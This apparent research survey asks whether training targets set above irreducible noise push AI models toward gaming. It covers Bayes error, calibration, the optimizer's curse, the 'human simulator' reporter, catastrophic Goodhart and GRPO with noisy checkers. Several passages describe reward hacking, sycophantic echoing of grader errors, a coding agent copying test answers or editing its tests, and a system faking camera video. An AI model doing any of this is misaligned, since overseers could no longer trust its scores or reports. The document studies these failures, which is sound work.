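# Training targets above irreducible noise, and whether they push AI models toward gaming

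## Noise, the achievable ceiling and gaming

Training adjusts a machine-learning model so that it scores better on examples. If some of the examples have wrong answers, or if chance partly decides the outcomes, even a perfect model scores below 100%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, note that researchers have paid relatively little attention to where this limit lies. A developer who does not know the limit can easily set a goal above it.

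The model may then stop improving. The worry is that it will instead gain the missing points by means such as flattering its grader or exploiting a flaw in the test. Researchers call it gaming, or reward hacking, when a model raises its measured score in ways that do not serve the intended task.

### Labels and rewards

In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input and a label, such as an X-ray and a doctor's diagnosis. A loss function compares each prediction with its label and gives a number that is lower for better predictions. Training lowers its average over the training pairs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) explain in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that this average only estimates the expected loss on new cases from the same source, which is what the developer wants to know. A large network can memorise every label in its training data,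 including the wrong ones, without getting better at predicting new cases.

Language models usually also go through reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, an evaluator gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main sources of these rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the choices. Other developers use a second AI model as the judge. For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic checker such as an answer key or a set of software tests. All of these rewards are stand-ins for what the developer wants, and a wrong answer key puts an error into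 the reward much as a wrong diagnosis puts one into the labels.

### Where a ceiling comes from

Some outcomes are random even given all the model's inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's standard example is a coin flip, where even the best possible model can give only probabilities for heads and tails. They call this aleatoric uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is as unsure as someone watching a coin flip, but can look the word up in a dictionary. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the inputs. Two groups of patients may overlap completely on one measurement and separate cleanly once a doctor adds another, so the achievable ceiling depends on both the task and the information available.

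Labels can also be wrong at random. Ushio and colleagues describe a case where two classes are perfectly distinct but each label flips with a fixed probability. With a flip rate of 10%, a model that always identifies the true class still disagrees with a tenth of the labels, and no model can do better on new ones. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a given distribution of data is called the Bayes error. For two classes, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, write it as the probability of the less likely class at each input, averaged over all inputs. A model whose test error falls below the Bayes error has probably overfitted the test set. Usage varies, and *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method, counts label noise as a kind of aleatoric uncertainty. Keeping the terms apart is useful because a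 wrong label has a correct value that someone could in principle recover.

Systematic label errors follow patterns that a model can predict from the input. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split human labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, and momentary slips from tiredness or distraction. Slips are close to random, but an ambiguous item can lead everyone to the same wrong label, and an annotator with a strong prior view may repeatedly favour one label. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) notes that human errors correlate with the text being labelled, so a model may learn them.

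An overall error rate does not distinguish random label errors from systematic ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated two annotators. One flipped 15% of labels at random, while the other was right 93.8% of the time but missed 30% of the positive cases in one group and only 3% in the other. Only the second annotator's mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn, even though that annotator was more accurate overall.

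### Limits of ability and impossible tasks

A model can also fail because the task is too hard for it, even though the answer key is correct and a better model would find the answer. The data imposes no ceiling in this case, so more training or a larger model may close the gap.

Faults in measurement can look like limits of a model's ability, and people have mistaken one for the other on a large scale. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that frontier models appeared to get wrong and attribute each error to the model, the grading software or the benchmark. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only four of the 152 audited cases were genuine model errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, though this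 isn't a clean comparison because only 116 of the 202 questions survived the review.

Other tasks are impossible by construction, even without randomness. If a programming exercise comes with tests that contradict its written instructions, no program can both follow the instructions and pass the tests. On a noisy task, honest work still earns most of the points. A model that cheats when honest work earns nothing may not cheat when it earns 90%, so results from one setting do not carry over to the other without further evidence.

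### A worked example

Suppose a weather forecaster's instruments give the same readings on a set of days, and it rains on 80% of them. Forecasting "rain" every time is right 80% of the time, and forecasting "dry" every time is right 20% of the time. Any mixture of the two falls in between, so no forecast based on those readings has an expected accuracy above 80%.

Accuracy registers only which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. To judge the stated probability, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, describe two standard scores, both lower for better forecasts. Log loss, which machine-learning researchers also call cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and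 no rain as 0. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for both outcomes and so gives twice the figures used here.)

If the forecaster says 80%, the expected log loss is

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.500 nats,

and the expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. For a general forecast q, the expected Brier score works out to 0.16 + (q − 0.8)². The 0.16 comes from the weather and the squared term from the forecaster, who can remove it only by saying 80%.

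| Forecast of rain | Expected accuracy | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.545 | 0.170 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.929 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 80% | infinite | 0.200 |

When the true probability is 80%, forecasting 99% instead leaves accuracy unchanged but nearly doubles the expected log loss. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Log loss is strictly proper, so exaggerated forecasts on new days will score worse than the ceiling on average.

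Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Their usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

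ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|.

The forecaster who always says 99% has an ECE of 0.19, and the one who says 80% has an ECE of zero.

A low ECE alone is weak evidence that a predictor is good. As Ushio and colleagues point out, a predictor that always gives the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between cases. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives an example with image classifiers. One recalibration method cut average miscalibration to about a seventh on a ten-class dataset, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On a hundred-class dataset, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Resin recommends splitting a proper score into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the forecasts tell cases apart) and the uncertainty of the outcomes, so that a gain in one cannot mask a loss in another.

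### Two ceilings

The statistical ceiling is the highest expected score any predictor can reach on fresh data. For classification accuracy, it equals one minus the Bayes error. The honest ceiling is the highest expected score a model can reach by doing the intended task. For the rain forecasts, both are 80%.

When label errors are systematic, the highest score a model can reach by answering truthfully is lower than the highest score it can reach by imitating the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 10% of a stream of questions. If the errors are random, a model that knows every true answer scores 90%, and so does the best possible imitator of the key. If the key is instead wrong exactly when the user has stated a mistaken belief, because the graders went along with the user, the truthful model still scores 90%. But a model that adopts the user's mistakes and otherwise answers correctly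 scores 100%, on new questions as well as old ones. A model can gain those extra ten points only by departing from the task.

Errors in real answer keys leave room for gaming. On ArabicMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Arabic, wrong keys limit the practically achievable score to about 96%, a figure *Jais 3* (2026) cites from the exam's own paper. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched seven benchmarks for faulty keys by finding questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones. Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules or from older datasets that later benchmarks had copied. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but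 Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

Most reward models in that audit showed no such tendency, and another audit, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), offers evidence against it. The task is to decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. After experts changed 211 labels, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers on those items were newly marked right and five newly marked wrong, even though the old, wrong labels had long been public. A model that could score above the honest ceiling will not necessarily do so.

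### Three outcomes to test separately

A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) measures this as confidence minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) drops the sign and so cannot distinguish the two. The result also depends on which labels are used. If the true class is always clear but 20% of labels are randomly flipped, a model that is 99% sure of the true class will look badly overconfident when measured against the noisy labels, even though it is right about the true class.

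Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. Users are often right, so agreement alone does not show sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) have their grader determine whether the user's claim is valid before it classifies the model's response, and they count only unwarranted agreement as sycophancy.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner of the training pictures, and the network learned to go by location rather than shape. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. Ordinary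 overfitting shows up on new data of the same kind, but to find a shortcut, an experimenter has to break the link between the cue and the answer.

Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy and several other failures as different ways of exploiting one gap between the reward and the true objective. That may describe reward training correctly, but it is a poor guide to interpreting experiments. Evidence that noisy labels produce overconfidence is not evidence that they produce sycophancy, or vice versa, because overconfidence worsens a proper score on fresh data, whereas sycophancy improves the score wherever graders favour agreement.

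### How a target enters training

A target is a score that a model has to reach in training, in selection or in response to a prompt. Raising the target affects the model only if it changes some part of the procedure. Subtracting a constant from the loss, for example, has no effect because every training step stays the same.

- Developers may drive the loss toward zero. Log loss reaches zero only when the model gives every label a probability of 1, while the best possible value on new days in the rain example is 0.500. Guo and colleagues observe that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence.
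- A stopping rule may say "train until validation accuracy reaches 90%". On the rain task, training then runs until the budget is gone or a lucky sample ends it.
- Developers usually save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score. They need not name a number, but the choice favours copies that were lucky on the validation data. It also depends on the metric. In one run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch in which log loss on the test data was getting worse, so choosing by accuracy meant choosing a worse-calibrated model.
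- A pass threshold gives a reward only above a certain score. If honest work cannot reach it, all honest attempts earn the same zero, and an attempt that games the test is the only kind that training can reinforce.
- A prompt may contain the number, as when a user tells a coding agent to reach 95% accuracy. Here the target can affect behaviour without any change to the parameters.

Noise, too much training and a flawed reward can each do harm even when the target is reachable, and many experiments change several of them at once. The evidence therefore needs to show whether raising the target from below the ceiling to above it, with the model, data and amount of training held fixed, makes a model more overconfident, more sycophantic or more inclined to exploit shortcuts. It also needs to show whether the effect differs when the ceiling is set by random noise, systematic label error or an impossible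 task.

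## Theory: where a score above the ceiling can come from

When a grader scores a model by the share of its answers that match recorded labels, the model cannot score above the honest ceiling if four conditions hold: it can learn an item's label only by working out the answer, the wrong labels follow no pattern, it cannot interfere with the grading, and the test is long enough for luck to average out. Under these conditions, the best it can do on each item is to give the answer most likely to be right, which is the intended task.

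A score above the ceiling therefore means that one of these conditions has failed. The model may have memorised labels, the developer may have picked a lucky run, the model may be predicting the labeller's errors, or it may be interfering with the measurement. (The developer may also have put the ceiling too low, in which case there is no surplus to explain.)

### Memorised labels

Suppose annotators flip 20% of the labels at random in a two-class task where the true class is always clear. A network that has memorised its training labels scores 100% on those items but at most 80% on new ones. If a quarter of the test items also appeared in the training data, its measured score can reach 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%.

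Memorising can also make a model worse on new items. A model might answer each new question with the stored label of the most similar training item. If the two items always share the same true class, and each label is independently right 80% of the time, the labels match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A model that had learned the true classes would match 80% of the new labels.

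Sometimes the input reveals the label, as when the file name of an X-ray contains the diagnosis. The model can use this cue on items it has never seen, so its surplus persists on new items until someone removes the cue. This leak raises the statistical ceiling, because the file name is part of the input, but it does not change the honest ceiling.

### Luck in selection

Suppose a developer trains twenty models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on its own fresh sample of 400 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. Some models will score above 80% and some below, and the developer keeps the highest.

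If F(v) is the probability that one run scores at most v, the probability that all n runs do so is F(v)ⁿ. This gives the distribution of the best score, whose average rises with n. The table uses a normal approximation, and every run in it is equally good.

| Number of runs | Expected surplus of the best, in standard errors | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 81.7% |
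| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |

With a target of 84%, a single run has about a 2.5% chance of passing, but at least one of twenty runs has roughly a 40% chance. If one passed, the developer would report a model four points above the ceiling, although no model's behaviour had changed. A larger test shrinks the effect. With 40,000 items per run, the best of twenty would score about 80.4%.

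*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. An analyst who makes unbiased estimates of several options' values and picks the option with the highest estimate should still expect it to fall short of that estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which carries over to training runs. The winner is the run with the highest measured score, and the best run is the one with the highest true accuracy. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best run's, and its true accuracy is no higher. So the winner's surplus, its measured score minus its true accuracy, is at least as large as the best run's. The best run's surplus averages zero, because its score is an unbiased estimate, so the winner's surplus averages zero or more.

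The calculation for twenty runs assumes independent errors. Developers often score all their runs or checkpoints on the same validation items, so a sample that happens to be easy raises every score together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are equally likely to be high or low. The chance that at least one estimate is high is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together, in which case choosing the higher one adds no bias. The surplus also shrinks when the runs differ more in true quality, because the best run then more often gets the highest score. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the original figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.

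Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the general effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people optimise for it. In their simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both high G and high noise. Suppose true accuracies have a mean of 76% and a standard deviation of two points, and the noise has the same standard deviation. The true accuracy of a run that scores 82% is then probably below the 80% ceiling, with a best estimate of 79%, halfway between 76% and 82%.

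Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. These positions are compatible because Bayes' rule corrects what the developer should expect from the winning run, as in the 79% estimate, but leaves the run's raw score inflated. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may not know the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. A developer who can collect new test items can more simply score the winner again on those.

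### The labeller's errors

Suppose annotators mislabel 200 of 1,000 questions. A truthful model that knows every answer scores 80%, and if the mistakes are random, no model can score higher on new questions. If annotators instead made all 200 mistakes by endorsing the user's wrong belief, a model that echoes the user on those questions and answers the rest correctly scores 100%.

A weaker bias in the labels may not reward echoing. Suppose users state a wrong belief on 300 of 1,000 questions and annotators endorse it on 200 of those, in no predictable pattern. The truthful model matches 700 + 100 = 800 labels and the echoing model matches 700 + 200 = 900. If annotators endorse the wrong belief on only 100 of the 300, the truthful model matches 900 labels and the echoing model 800. Copying an error raises an accuracy score only on a recognisable kind of question where the label is wrong more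 often than right.

A procedure that simply maximises the score favours a model that echoes the 200 predictable mistakes, with or without a target. A target matters if training stops once the model reaches it. A truthful model can reach a target of 75%, but a model has to echo at least half of the 200 mistakes to reach 90%.

In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop this into a general argument about training models to answer questions honestly. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. To forecast well, the predictor may need to represent facts that the video does not show, such as a thief having tampered with the camera. The developers want access to those facts, so they train a second part, the reporter, to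 answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers after watching the video.

Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads the state of the diamond from the predictor's internal state and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. When people make a mistake, only the human simulator reproduces it, so it gets the better training score. If the 200 mistakes in the earlier example came from people misreading the video, the direct translator would match 800 labels and the human simulator would match all 1,000.

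If there were no labelling mistakes, the two reporters would score equally, and the outcome would depend on which kind of solution the training procedure tends to find. Christiano and colleagues give a reason it might be the human simulator. In a toy world made of a grid of cells, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people talk about, while the human simulator needs only the rougher rules by which people recognise objects. As the number of cells per object grows, the direct translator can become more complicated than the human simulator.

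They also think some mistakes may be tolerable. If a training procedure favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so with few enough errors. By their estimate, a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples to learn honest answers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest widening the margin by penalising only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so they show that the human simulator could arise but don't estimate how likely it is.

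Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of the argument into a theorem. They reward an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess, and they call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally under every change to its environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would give, including the wrong ones. If the mistakes are unpredictable, honest answers may still earn the most reward. The theorem covers a single decision that does not affect the rest of the environment, and it depends heavily on the assumption of perfect optimisation. Real models do not optimise perfectly, and a model that never learns to recognise the evaluator's mistakes cannot exploit them.

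A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In that case, training that does not distinguish between robustly capable agents may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This conclusion is weaker than the first theorem's because an honest agent would have done equally well in training.

Low average error in a reward model also gives only limited protection, because reinforcement learning changes which answers the reward model has to judge. In a paper at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, Lukas Fluri and co-authors give the example of harmful chatbot replies in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such replies are so rare in the training data that a reward model could score them far too highly with almost no effect on its average error. A language model trained against it could then learn to produce such replies all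 the time.

For any fixed average error, some reward model within that error will provably favour a bad policy if the data contain too few examples of what the policy does. A penalty for departing from the original model does not remove the problem in general. This is a worst-case result, which shows that such a reward model exists but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Interference with the measurement

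Manheim and Garrabrant use the term metric manipulation for setting a measure directly without changing what it is supposed to track, as when a teacher alters students' grades. In their scheme, the person who set the goal may do this by mistake, but it is a separate, adversarial problem when an agent does it in response to an incentive. Their example of the adversarial problem is the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras and kill them for the money.

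Random noise does not limit how much an agent can raise its score by tampering with the measurement. An agent that can overwrite the answer key can score 100% on predicting coin flips. Tampering requires some way to affect the measurement, such as a coding agent's ability to edit its own tests. An image classifier that outputs only a class name has no way to do this, so experiments on such classifiers cannot show whether an unreachable target leads to tampering.

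Interference can also create the labelling errors that raise a model's score. In the vault example, a system that chooses actions by how good the predicted video looks to people might find a series of actions that makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. People judging the video would then approve the result in good faith. Adding more cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, because a more capable system might find a way to fake the video from all of them.

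### Random noise and stated confidence

Random noise gives a model no reason to exaggerate its confidence on fresh data if training uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event happens with probability p, given everything the model can observe, and the model forecasts q. The expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss has a single minimum at q = p. The Brier score is also lowest there, because the rain example's 0.16 + (q − 0.8)² becomes p(1 − p) + (q − p)² for a general p. More noise moves p closer to one half, and the best forecast moves with it. Demanding a lower loss than p allows does not change where the minimum is.

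Random label errors can make the best-scoring model underconfident about the true class. If annotators flip 20% of the labels at random, the best-scoring forecast gives the true class a probability of only 80%, even when that class is obvious.

The proof assumes that the outcome is still uncertain when the model makes its forecast. This assumption fails for training items that the network has memorised, and the same rule then favours a confidence of 100%. The network can become overconfident on new items if it carries this certainty over to them. The cause is then repeated training on a limited set of labels, and noise contributes by giving the network wrong labels to memorise.

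Many language models learn from a reward that is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the model also states its confidence, the stated number doesn't affect the reward, just as forecasts of 80% and 99% had the same accuracy in the rain example. Training on this reward alone therefore doesn't constrain the model's stated confidence, which can depend on other influences, such as tendencies it had before this training. The reward also doesn't favour admitting uncertainty unless the developer adds some credit for abstaining.

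The probability with which the model produces each answer is a different matter. Suppose one answer is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the model gives the likelier answer with probability s. Its expected reward is

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s,

which is highest at s = 1. The best policy is to give the same answer every time, although it is wrong in one case out of five. Anyone who reads s as the model's confidence will find it overconfident, even on fresh data. With log loss, the best value of s would have been 0.8. Accuracy-only reward can therefore turn random noise into overconfident answer probabilities, with no labelling pattern to exploit and no target above the ceiling. How far training actually moves s depends on the learning algorithm.

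Friedl and colleagues point out that proper scoring is limited for language models because the rules require a probability for every possible outcome, whereas a chatbot usually just asserts an answer. They also ask whether honesty carries over when no one is scoring the model, which the proof does not cover.

### Large errors in the reward

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model with an honest ceiling of 80% can score at most 20 points above it. A learned reward model's scores may have no upper limit, so a few answers with enormous scoring errors could dominate the average reward.

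Developers usually try to contain such errors with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the penalty discourages a model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. If π is the trained model, π₀ the original and U the measured reward, training maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

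The sum runs over all possible answers y. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this penalty is enough. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as some exponential.

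If the original model's reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy makes the rare answers that score above some very high value slightly more common. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed, the same change gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because such answers are far rarer under the original model.

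When the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, these policies can earn enormous rewards while their answers are no better on average than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof shows that such policies exist but leaves open whether training will find them. They consider it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence will grow, which may still allow true quality to improve.

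The result is the opposite for light-tailed errors. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so optimising the flawed reward still produces better answers.

They also study replacing the KL penalty with a pass threshold, which is closer to setting a target. They keep only the original model's answers whose measured reward exceeds t, and then raise t. If the true value V and the error X are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, an answer with measured reward t has an expected true value of t/2, so a higher threshold selects better answers. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of the answers that pass falls back towards the original average as t rises,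 because an extreme reward is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good answer.

The favourable result requires the error to be independent of V. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But almost every answer that passes a high threshold is a mediocre one with a large error, so the average true value of passing answers stays at about 1 or below however high the threshold goes. Kwa and colleagues think some form of dependence may explain why earlier experiments found true quality falling under heavy optimisation.

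The tests on real reward models covered one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores looked light-tailed for the Pythia-based model on random text and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The tests also included a search for text that would get an unusually high score from Starling. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and added only about 0.02 to the average reward. A more powerful search might find worse cases, and results from two reward models are weak evidence about others.

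El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation does not help achieve the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues define it, requires only the weak form, because the optimised model's answers end up no better than the original model's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the classification to cases where the error and the goal are not independent.

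*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making very rare answers common. Any fixed limit on this divergence also bounds the measured reward, even for some heavy-tailed rewards, though the proof excludes tails as heavy as 1/x³. Limiting the measured reward still does not guarantee that true quality improves.

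These theorems have little bearing on training with a pass-or-fail checker. A reward of 0 or 1 has no tail, so it rules out catastrophic Goodhart in this sense. The favourable result does not apply either, because it requires a true value with no upper limit. A model can still raise its score from an honest ceiling of 80% to 100% if it can predict the checker's mistakes or tamper with the checker.

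## Theory: how noisy rewards steer reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works in small steps and can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. Whether an exploit becomes dominant depends on how often the model produces it at the start of training and on how its pass rate compares with those of other answers.

### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, called rollouts, and the checker gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts the reward rᵢ of rollout i into an advantage:

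Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε).

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and one of eight rollouts passes. The passing rollout's advantage is about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't affect that prompt's update, although a penalty for moving away from the original model still may.

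A reward therefore has no effect on training until some rollout earns it, whether the problem has no solution, is beyond the model's ability, or has a wrong answer key that no rollout matches. The formula also treats every pass alike, whether it came from luck, skill or an exploit. If one rollout in 1,000 uses a working exploit, about one in 125 groups of eight will contain it. On an impossible task, that rollout will usually be the only pass in its group and get the full +2.65. In a large group where 80% of the rollouts pass honestly, it would get only about +0.5.

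A pass threshold above the honest ceiling can also give every honest attempt the same reward. Suppose a coding agent makes three honest attempts at building a classifier on a task with an honest ceiling of 80%, and they reach 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy. If the reward is accuracy, their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2, so training favours the best attempt. If the reward is instead 1 for reaching 90% and 0 otherwise, all three advantages are zero. If a fourth attempt copied its answers from the test file, it would pass and get an advantage of about +1.7.

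### True and false passes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what GRPO does when the checker makes mistakes. They sort answers into good and bad. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the checker passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. The key quantity is the difference,

J = TPR − FPR.

A good answer's expected reward is the TPR and a bad one's is the FPR, so their expected advantages differ by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of bad answers and η is the learning rate, then on average

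dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so bad answers eventually disappear when J is positive and replace good ones when it is negative. When J is zero, the checker passes good and bad answers equally often, and training has no consistent direction. Progress is slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, because p²(1 − p)² is then close to zero.

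In this model, a low ceiling does not by itself push training towards bad answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 20% of good answers, the honest ceiling is 80%, but training still moves towards good answers as long as the checker passes less than 80% of bad ones.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests, then flipped the result at random with chosen probabilities. Training used 10,239 problems, eight rollouts per prompt and 1,410 steps, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, measured on 594 problems the model had not trained on. Its accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

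| J | Bad programs passed | Good programs rejected | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change and the difference between the two runs with J = 0.3 both match the theory. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 when all the errors are good programs rejected and about 0.7 when they are all bad programs accepted, so the equation predicts faster early progress in the first case.

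The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain, because J/σ is only about −0.2 there. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer programs that exceed the length limit. The training software gives such programs a reward of zero, which would add false rejections and lower J further.

### Does noise change only the speed?

Rad and colleagues conclude from the equation that, as long as J is positive, noise changes only the rate of learning, so a noisy checker should eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one. The experiment was too short to confirm this. After 1,410 steps the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and the researchers make no firm claim about what accuracy these runs would have finally reached.

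Even in theory, the delay can be long. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. For a checker that misjudges a quarter of good answers and a quarter of bad ones, their equation gives this twofold slowdown when half the answers are bad. When only 1% are bad, the slowdown is about ninefold, so the last few errors take much longer to remove.

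The conclusion also depends on training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the share of bad answers settles where the penalty balances the reward. Noise weakens the reward's effect at every value of p, so a noisy checker leaves more bad answers there.

The equation describes average changes over small steps. It applies only if some answers are good at the start, because a behaviour that never appears can't be rewarded. The most important assumption for gaming is that pass rates don't vary among bad answers or among good ones. The coding experiment met this condition by design, because the random flips didn't depend on how a program was wrong, so no bad program could gain an edge by exploiting them.

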